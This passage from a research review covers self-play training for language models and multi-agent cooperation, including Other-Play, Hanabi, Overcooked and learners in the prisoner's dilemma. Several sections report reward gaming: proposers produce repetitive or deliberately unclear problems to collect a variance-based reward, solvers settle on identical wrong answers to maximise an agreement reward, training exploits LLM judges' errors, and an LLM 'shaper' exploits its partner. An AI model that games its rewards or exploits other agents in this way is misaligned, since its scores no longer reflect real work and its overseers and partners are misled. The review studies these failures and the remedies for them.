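where a is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. It pays nothing when a is outside a target range, from 0.3 to 0.7 in the experiments described below.

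This reward measures only how much the solver's answers vary. A proposer can earn it by writing endless versions of one problem, or by writing a question so unclear that the answers vary.

### How the supply of useful problems runs out

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. The solver's average agreement on new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the larger one, so the typical problem had become too easy to use. By the last round, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's problems fell in the target range.

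The proposer kept returning to the same few types of question but changed the wording, so a standard measure of repeated wording stayed flat throughout. After five rounds, the larger solver averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% before training. The smaller solver improved more, from 30.1% to 38.3%.

Proposals can also become complicated without becoming useful. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it increasingly proposed theorems that joined many claims with "or". More than 80% of its theorems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the problems they wanted to solve, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these theorems than of the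 cleaner ones, but practising on them helped less with the target problems.

The solver can also cause self-play to stall. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different continuations, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce it. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with a group-relative method called CISPO, its entropy fell quickly and its eight attempts at a problem became nearly identical. The attempts then usually all succeeded or all failed, which left little training signal for the solver and no reward for the proposer. Self-play did no better than CISPO without a proposer.

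Training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time kept the entropy stable. A problem caused by the choice of solver algorithm can therefore look like a failure of the proposer.

### Four remedies

Dineen and colleagues' vocabulary dropout randomly blocks 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens (words and pieces of words), except those needed for formatting. The blocked set changes with every batch, so the proposer cannot keep using the same phrase or template. With 25% blocked, the larger solver averaged 43.8%, 4.4 points higher than with ordinary R-Zero. The smaller solver gained 1.0 point with 15% blocked but lost 1.8 points with 25% blocked.

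The larger model's gain is somewhat uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. The score on one benchmark, AMC, rose by 10.9 points, but the score without dropout had a standard error of 7.7. Excluding AMC reduces the average gain to about 3.1 points.

A separate test gives better evidence that the problems themselves improved. Dineen and colleagues took the final problems from the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and used them to train a fresh 4-billion-parameter model. It reached 41.3% when trained on the dropout problems and 38.2% when trained on the ordinary ones.

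Bailey and colleagues directly reward the quality of the proposed problems. Their proposer is given a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler related one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. They applied the method to 3,323 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round.

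A curve fitted to the results predicts that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the problems, a rate 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the guide, the predicted rate is 65.5%. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates vary when some data are left out. Self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning when the proposer had no guide and saw no unsolved theorem. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the proposer an unsolved theorem.

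After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model trained on the same problems and used about 1,900 attempts per problem, counting its attempts at invented theorems. Still, the result shows that self-play can turn computing power into proofs for much longer than the R-Zero runs did.

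Another approach is to keep a record of what the proposer has already covered, much as population training keeps old opponents. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorts problems into 128 groups by meaning and keeps a running count for each group. The proposer's reward is

difficulty reward × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

where n is the count for the problem's group and m is the average count. A problem of suitable difficulty earns 6 times the difficulty reward in an untouched group, 2.8 times in an average one and 1.7 times in a group with twice the average count. A problem that is too easy or too hard earns nothing in any group.

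This method, called Prism, scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC and 3.68 points higher on Minerva Math, another mathematics benchmark. Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver, so these gains reflect both changes. The groups come from about 12,500 existing mathematics problems, so people still determined the range of topics.

The fourth remedy uses outside software to check the problems. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Zero, which covers planning problems such as choosing the cheapest delivery schedule. The proposer writes each problem as a description in words, a mathematical version and code. An optimisation program solves the mathematical version, and the proposer receives no reward if no optimal solution exists. The solver is given only the description in words and must reach the same optimal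 value.

Jiang and colleagues report that OPT-Zero matches leading methods that rely on human or teacher-made data. However, its software cannot check whether a problem's description matches the mathematical version. If the description allows ten trucks and the mathematical version allows twelve, a solver that follows the description correctly can be marked wrong.

### What keeps training from collapsing

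Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, set out to find which outside checks matter. In a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base writes a short Python program and then predicts its output. They varied three things:

- The solver's reward depends either on the program's real output or on how many of its 16 answers agree.
- The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, judged by either the real output or the output that the proposer claims.
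- A gate admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable program enters the training data.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one result.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
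| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, whether training worked depended on the gate. Without it, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, because 16 identical wrong answers earn the maximum reward. A solver rewarded for matching the real output also failed without the gate, because the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on random ordering or other accidents, so the reward no longer measured understanding.

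Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters more than the reward. But the gate runs each program, so it is itself a check from outside the model. Surprisingly, with the gate on, a solver trained without feedback on whether its answers were correct did almost as well as one trained with that feedback.

The conclusion is limited because, in the small language, a reward tied to the real output prevented collapse even without the gate, although accuracy stayed close to its starting level. The proposer's reward in these experiments also keeps rising as the solver's success rate falls to zero, so a reward that excluded impossible tasks might behave differently without a gate.

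Pu and colleagues also found that when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, giving the proposer access to real outputs made the Python solver collapse faster. They suggest that clean, well-structured tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. In the small language, however, the same change led to higher final accuracy (38% instead of 18%), so the effect may not be general.

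The researchers then admitted some of the rejected programs, computing both rewards without real outputs. Admitting 20% of them lowered accuracy only from 67.4% to 65.1%, but admitting 40% lowered it to 0.4%. The gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on training tasks gave an earlier warning, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5% were admitted. An average over several kinds of test still looked normal at 40%, because it included easier and less closely related tasks.

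The exact thresholds are uncertain because individual runs may vary a lot. Admitting 5% from the start left accuracy at 66.8%, but accuracy fell to 48.1% by step 500 in a run that began admitting 5% after step 150.

Even a strict gate, which prevented collapse, did not keep new problems coming. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the training data. The solver learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly by replaying old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

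R-Zero shows that some progress is possible without any outside check. In Dineen and colleagues' version, the solver earns reward for matching the proposer's stated answer, and the 4-billion-parameter model still gained 8 points. The target range may have helped by discarding problems on which the solver nearly always agrees, which keeps training from settling on them. Training stalled, whereas Pu and colleagues saw it collapse.

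The models trained in these experiments all had at most 8 billion parameters. A larger proposer might generate better problems, or it might still run out of new ones after covering a wider range. Bailey and colleagues leave the effect of model size an open question.

### When nothing can check the answer

The lack of a reliable check matters more as training continues. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, 56% to 81% of the proposer's stated answers were correct in the first round, depending on the condition, but only about 32% to 39% were correct by the last. Accuracy fell both with and without vocabulary dropout. The solver's answers vary both when a problem is hard and when it makes no sense, so agreement among them is not enough to tell hard problems from nonsensical ones.

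Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report a similar decline when models train repeatedly on their own answers to mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds brought little or no gain. They attribute this to accumulated errors in the answers.

For creative writing or scientific hypotheses, another language model usually acts as a judge in place of a checker. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them through length, formatting or tone. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. Training against even the best of these judges could reward answers that exploit its remaining errors.

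In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement tends to be strongest where checks are most reliable. They rank proof checkers first, followed by running code, learned judges and a model's confidence in its own answers. They present this as a qualitative pattern, and it could partly arise because progress is easier to measure where answers are easy to check.

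In Bailey and colleagues' work, a language model guide helped choose useful problems, but Lean still checked every proof. To test self-play directly on open-ended tasks, researchers could train a model against a judge and collect blind human ratings after each round. If the judge's scores kept rising after the human ratings leveled off, further training would be exploiting the judge's errors rather than improving the answers.

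## Do agents trained together cooperate with strangers?

In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes usually help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that picks a move guaranteeing a payoff of at least 3 and gets 7 because the opponent replies badly. In a common-payoff game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. An agent may pick a move worth 8 if its partner follows up correctly, but get only 1 because the partner does not.

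*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) points out that rivals keep creating new challenges for each other, whereas cooperating copies stop doing so once they reach an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Any private code they have developed works between them, so training does not discourage it.

### Ten levers

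*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game for two players who cannot communicate to illustrate the problem. Each player pulls one of ten levers, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers look identical and give a reward of 1, while the tenth gives 0.9.

A learner whose partner still chooses at random averages 0.1 from each of the nine identical levers and 0.09 from the tenth. Agents trained together therefore settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but which one they settle on is random. Two agents from separate runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both had learned to pull the tenth lever.

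Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. The agents' designers may agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the strategies it produces. Researchers usually measure this ability with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that agents depend on the partners they trained with.

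### Training under random labels

Ordinary self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the average return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the game's symmetries. A symmetry renames states, observations and actions in a way that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine identical levers and leave the tenth in place. An agent that favours one of the nine now matches its relabelled partner one time in nine and averages 0.11. An agent that pulls the tenth lever always matches and earns 0.9. The tenth lever would be the better choice even if only two levers paid 1, since a stranger would then match half the time.

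Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use Other-Play, neither gains by switching to another learning rule, and no other stable pair of rules yields a higher reward. The proof assumes that designers cannot tell symmetric options apart, so they cannot favour one strategy over relabelled versions of it.

The proof identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that a learner will find it. Under random relabelling, the tenth lever is the better choice only if the partner pulls it more than 11% of the time, and a partner choosing at random pulls it 10% of the time. Agents with an unlucky start could therefore learn to pull one of the nine identical levers instead, although those in the paper's experiments learned to pull the tenth.

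### Secret codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they must play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for up to 25 points, and the game ends after three mistakes. A player can use up a scarce token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a particular colour or number.

The colours are interchangeable, so agents trained through self-play can give them any meaning. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

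Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, all based on SAD, a strong self-play method for Hanabi. With Other-Play, each agent saw the colours in its own random order. Some agents also learned to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
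| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores with almost no loss in self-play. Card prediction raised them slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Other-Play also leaves some codes intact. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which Other-Play's shuffling of the colours doesn't prevent.

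Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent, and 45% of those games ended after three mistakes. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of games ended that way. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so a high cross-play score is not enough to predict good play with people.

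Later evidence on Other-Play is mixed. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) added Other-Play to three learning methods for Hanabi, and average cross-play scores fell each time, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 with SAD. Its SAD agents trained without Other-Play coordinated much better than those in the original experiment, perhaps because they all used the same network design, so Other-Play had less room to improve their scores. Replacing a fifth of the partner's actions with random ones late in training raised the scores of all three methods, though only from 14.12 to 14.70 with SAD.

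*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that share a learning rule still coordinate if their programmers implement it differently. It used 11 implementations of the Other-Play learning rule in Yokai, another cooperative benchmark. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from other implementations. This supports the usual practice of varying only the random seed, at least for one learning rule in one game.

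### What Other-Play takes for granted

To use Other-Play, the designer has to specify the game's symmetries. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general.

One training method starts with a partner that acts at random, so its hints carry no hidden meaning. The first agent learns its best response to that partner, and each later agent learns its best response to the one before it. A final agent then trains with the whole series. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this in Hanabi without success. Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the agents in the series at once, which kept each one from depending too closely on a finished partner. Their final agent set a new record when paired with a program trained to imitate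 people from more than 200,000 online games.

A second objection is that some conventions are useful. Drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, even though either side would work. If the ten levers were numbered, two people might both pull lever 1 and earn the full reward. Other-Play loses this advantage when it treats the levers as interchangeable.

### Learning people's habits

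If strangers already share conventions, an agent can learn them from data. Carroll and colleagues tested this in the cooking game Overcooked. They used about 16 recorded games per kitchen to train a simple model to imitate people, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a population of agents.

Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

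The agent trained with a human model had a larger advantage over self-play agents when paired with a simulated human than with real people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them. They also acknowledge that the human model's erratic play may have helped by putting the agent in more varied situations during training.

The problem also arises outside common-payoff games, as in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory but need one another's support, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, self-play reached an equilibrium very different from the way people play. One DORA agent among six agents based on human data did no better than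 average, while one agent based on human data among six DORA agents lost badly.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) keeps the agent close to human behaviour with a penalty. The agent maximises

expected payoff − λ × (distance from the human policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

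(human probability of the action) × e^(expected payoff / λ)

Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%. If the moves are equally good, the agent keeps those proportions. If the rarer move is worth 1 more, the agent chooses it 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2. The agent therefore keeps to human habits unless it gains enough by departing from them. In earlier work that the paper describes, an agent with this kind of penalty predicted human moves at least as well as one that only imitated people, and it played much better.

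### Many partners or many kitchens

Human data is expensive to collect, so other researchers try to prepare agents for strangers without it. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with varied partners. The method is named after fictitious play, which trains against past policies.

In the first stage, 32 agents learn Overcooked by self-play from different random starts, so they develop different habits. The designers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training. In the second stage, a new agent trains with all 96 saved partners, which include beginners as well as experts. The partners' policies no longer change, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

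Agents trained with both beginners and finished partners did better than agents trained with finished partners only. When paired with a program that imitates people, they and their partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained without beginners. When paired with a partner that had not learned anything, they delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play outscored those trained through self-play, in a population, or with a human model, and people also preferred them as partners.

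Strouse and colleagues note that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. Their partners all pursue the same task reward, whereas people have their own preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds kitchens with both onions and tomatoes, where players who fail to coordinate can make a mixed soup that earns nothing. An agent that has only met partners who make onion soup could easily ruin the plan of someone making tomato soup.

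Jha and colleagues vary the kitchen instead of the partner. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains one agent by self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Because the layout keeps changing, the agent gains little from a private code that depends on a particular counter or corner, and more from general habits that work in any layout, such as getting out of its partner's way.

This agent never trained in the five standard kitchens, but it still scored higher there in cross-play than agents that had, including those trained with Fictitious Co-Play. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero. Those agents had never seen a second layout, so their scores show how narrow their training was, not that varied partners are useless.

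With 80 human participants, the agent trained in many kitchens outscored Fictitious Co-Play but not E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. People still rated the agent trained in many kitchens as the better partner, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent may lose points by adapting to people who play badly.

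Agents trained together in varied environments can still rely on conventions that strangers don't share. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, two agents earn a reward by meeting at either of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions.

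That agent learned with partners that had trained in many environments and were saved at several stages of skill. In Overcooked, it also scored highest with 73 human participants, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation, although the study did not include E3T. The agent also learned to predict the next state of the game and therefore, indirectly, its partner's next move. Cross-play scores fell clearly without this prediction training. Jha and colleagues had combined varied partners and varied environments without it and got poor results, so variety alone may not be enough.

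### Language models invent conventions

Language models can coordinate from a written description of a game without training on it. They share much of human culture, which might help them choose the same convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine small games.

In one cooperative game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. Two copies of an agent that have agreed on the light's meaning earn 10 by using it. With a stranger who shares Alice's code with probability p, the light earns 20p − 10 on average if Bob guesses, so it beats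 the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4.

Most of the leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the choice was arbitrary but still chose "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

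Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced its use of the safe option from about 75% to 5%, although the copies had no consistent code to rely on.

Shared meanings helped in some games. In a variant where Alice sees A or C and signals with 1 or 2, the models wrote programs that coordinated almost perfectly by matching alphabetical to numerical order. Learning rules that ignore labels choose the safe option in this variant and get a lower payoff. But labels can conflict with payoffs. When one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and a big red arrow marked a different one, some models chose the lever with the higher payoff and others chose the marked lever.

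Hayler and colleagues also gave every model the same written principle, which ruled out any signal that an equivalent one could replace. Models then removed the wall consistently, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the principle also prevented useful conventions. In games where partners could have built one over several rounds, the models kept choosing the safe option instead.

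### Separating skill from convention

A low cross-play score does not prove that two agents use different codes. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a game in which Alice again sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob can therefore identify the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone.

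They then tested how much of the problem in Overcooked has the same cause. They trained ten agents separately, recorded positions from games between them, and started further self-play from those positions, without ever training the agents together.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
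| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The other two standard kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions, rather than incompatible conventions, cause most of the difficulty. That fits Forced Coordination well, but in Coordination Ring 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained, and conventions such as which way to walk could account for much of that. The recorded positions may also have reflected the other agents' habits, so practising from them could have taught those habits as well as general skill.

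A cleaner test would have agents practice from varied positions reached by random play. It would also borrow a measurement from Carroll and colleagues, who trained an agent directly with the simulated human it would later face to see how well any agent could do with that partner. For two separately trained agents, researchers could compare the ordinary cross-play score, the score after practice, and the score of a new agent trained directly with one of the two. Improvement from practice would reflect skill, because the agents would learn nothing about their partner's conventions from it. Any further improvement from direct training would mostly reflect knowledge of those conventions. If practice closed most of the gap, the natural remedy would be more varied environments, but if only direct training closed it, agents would need varied partners, human data or an agreed convention.

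## Do self-interested learners cooperate when the payoffs stay as they are?

Some self-interested learners reach cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without any change to the payoffs, but others do not. Partners who share a reward only have to coordinate, whereas an agent in a mixed-motive game like this one may also gain by exploiting its partner. Advocates of prosocial rewards and reward transfers therefore conclude that designers should change the payoffs. Experiments by Foerster and colleagues seem to support this view, since their naive policy-gradient learners scored almost exactly the payoff for constant mutual defection, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium of the game.

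### How a learner and its copy escape defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learners that remember only the previous round. A learner keeps a table with one estimated value for cooperating and one for defecting after each possible outcome of that round, and it usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The two players are copies that choose their moves from the same table. Four strategies matter:

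| Strategy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After their moves differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

A sufficiently patient learner that plays against a copy of itself can settle on any of these except lose-shift. Pavlov cooperates most reliably. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both then cooperate again. After the same mistake, two grim-trigger players keep defecting until both happen to cooperate in the same round.

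Tit-for-tat is not on the list because a learner facing it would not adopt it. A tit-for-tat partner repeats the learner's last move, so if the learner has just cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, whatever the partner did last. The learner's best move is therefore the same whether the partner last cooperated or defected, but tit-for-tat would have the learner cooperate in the first case and defect in the second.

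Pavlov lasts only if the players care enough about the next round. With the payoffs used so far, a player who defects against a Pavlov partner gets 4 instead of 3. Both players then defect for one round, which pays 1 instead of 3, and return to cooperation. The deviation gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later, so it does not pay if

γ > (4 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

This condition makes cooperation possible, but constant defection is still an equilibrium too. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the learners can leave it if some of their initial estimates are optimistic, meaning higher than constant defection would justify. Take a discount factor of 0.6 and these starting values:

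| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| After both defected | 4 | 5 |
| After both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

Suppose that defecting also has the higher estimate after differing moves, and that the learners never explore. Training then goes through three stages:

1. Both players defect in every round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 5 towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.
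2. When this estimate drops below 4, both players start to cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, because 7 is more than 6. This is lose-shift, and it earns them 3 and 1 in alternate rounds. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4.375.
3. When that estimate drops below 6, both players also cooperate after mutual cooperation. They now earn 3 in every round, and the estimate for cooperating rises from 6 towards 7.5, so they keep doing it.

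For these payoffs, the proof requires the initial value of cooperating to lie between 2.5 and 4.375 after mutual defection and between 4.375 and 7.5 after mutual cooperation. In the paper's simulations, runs that broke one of the proof's conditions did not reach Pavlov.

A second theorem allows occasional random moves. If these are rare enough and the learning steps small enough, the pair very probably reaches either Pavlov or lose-shift. This doesn't guarantee steady cooperation, because lose-shift players cooperate only in every other round. In simulations, lower exploration rates and smaller learning steps made cooperation more likely, and learners with an exploration rate of 20% never cooperated. The payoffs also favoured cooperation. Exploiting a partner gained a learner 0.2 and then lost it 1.6, so Pavlov was stable for any discount factor above 1/8, and the learners used 0.6.

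Bertrand and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network. Because it is hard to set a network's initial estimates directly, they first trained it against a partner that chose at random and so cooperated half the time. The network learned to defect but also to expect high rewards. It then played against a copy of itself and learned Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. It began by learning to cooperate after its partner had exploited it. The proof describes a different route to Pavlov, so it does not fully explain this result.

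### Does it matter that both players are one learner?

The shared table matters most when cooperation begins, because both copies switch to cooperating in the same round and neither cooperates alone. A learner with its own table might switch alone, receive 0 and lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their analysis.

Separate learners can still learn to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, gave each of two players its own value table with random starting values. They used Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that averages over the learner's possible next actions instead of assuming it will take the best one. With one of their two sets of payoffs, Pavlov again needs a discount factor above 1/2 when exploration is rare, and the learners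 used 0.98 or 0.99.

To isolate the effect of chance, Barfuss and Meylahn first calculated how the learners would develop if every update used perfect averages. At most 40 to 50% of starting points then led to Pavlov. When the learners updated from batches of a few thousand actual rounds, the share rose above 80%, and in many settings it came close to 100%. Noise therefore favoured the better equilibrium, unlike in Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, where it drove learners to the worse one. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge a pair from constant defection or grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov.

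So the two players can cooperate without sharing a table, although they still had the same learning rule and settings. Training time is a bigger obstacle. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds, or 114 years at one round an hour. Those that learned from batches needed about 100,000 rounds, or 11 years. Owners would therefore have to train such agents in simulation and choose a stand-in for the rival.

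### Working out who the partner is

The choice of stand-in is decisive for more flexible learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game before each move. In games of 100 rounds, each player scored 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator scored 2, and the cooperator scored −1.

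Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy was described by five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments, but these were chosen at random. The models had to infer from play which kind of partner they faced. Weis and colleagues tried an ordinary policy-gradient method and their own method, in which the model predicts how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. With both methods, the learning models came to cooperate with each other.

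The models defected when they trained only against other learners, without the fixed strategies. They also defected when they trained against the mixture of learners and fixed strategies but were told each partner's identity at the start, including the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy.

The explanation builds on Meulemans and colleagues' account of how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation. A model that meets many unknown strategies learns to adapt during a game, while its weights stay fixed. A partner can exploit this adaptation much as it would exploit a naive learner's updates. If the model knows its partner in advance, it doesn't need to adapt and can defect against other learners, which then have no adaptation to shape.

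Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in steps. They first trained a model against fixed strategies only, and it learned to find a good response within a single game. They then froze that model and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first, taking a larger share of the reward. When they let two models that had learned to extort train together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first in its behaviour within games and then in its weights.

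The last step was less reliable with the policy-gradient method. Pairs trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. For the predictive method, the test without fixed strategies also removed the models' initial training on games between such strategies, so it changed two things at once. All the evidence comes from one two-action game and small networks with a 128-number memory.

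Even so, the result weakens the claim that selfish learners need different payoffs to cooperate. The same policy-gradient method produced defection or cooperation depending on which co-players the models trained with and what information they had about those co-players. The designer still had to intervene, but did so by changing the co-players instead of the payoffs.

### Language models that shape their partners

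Language models also adapt to what they see during a conversation, so they may be open to the same kind of influence. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on repeated two-player games. Two naive learners, updating their weights after every 20-round game, both ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and received a payoff of 1 each per round.

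The researchers then replaced one of the learners with a shaper based on the same idea as M-FOS. It updated only after a series of five games, and its prompt included a count of each outcome so far. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10. This went beyond extortion, as did M-FOS's result against a naive learner. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not produce the effect.

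In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of runs ended with both hunting hare. With one shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag, and each player earned 3.96. The results differ between the two games because the shaper acts in its own interest, and in the stag hunt it does best when its partner also does well.

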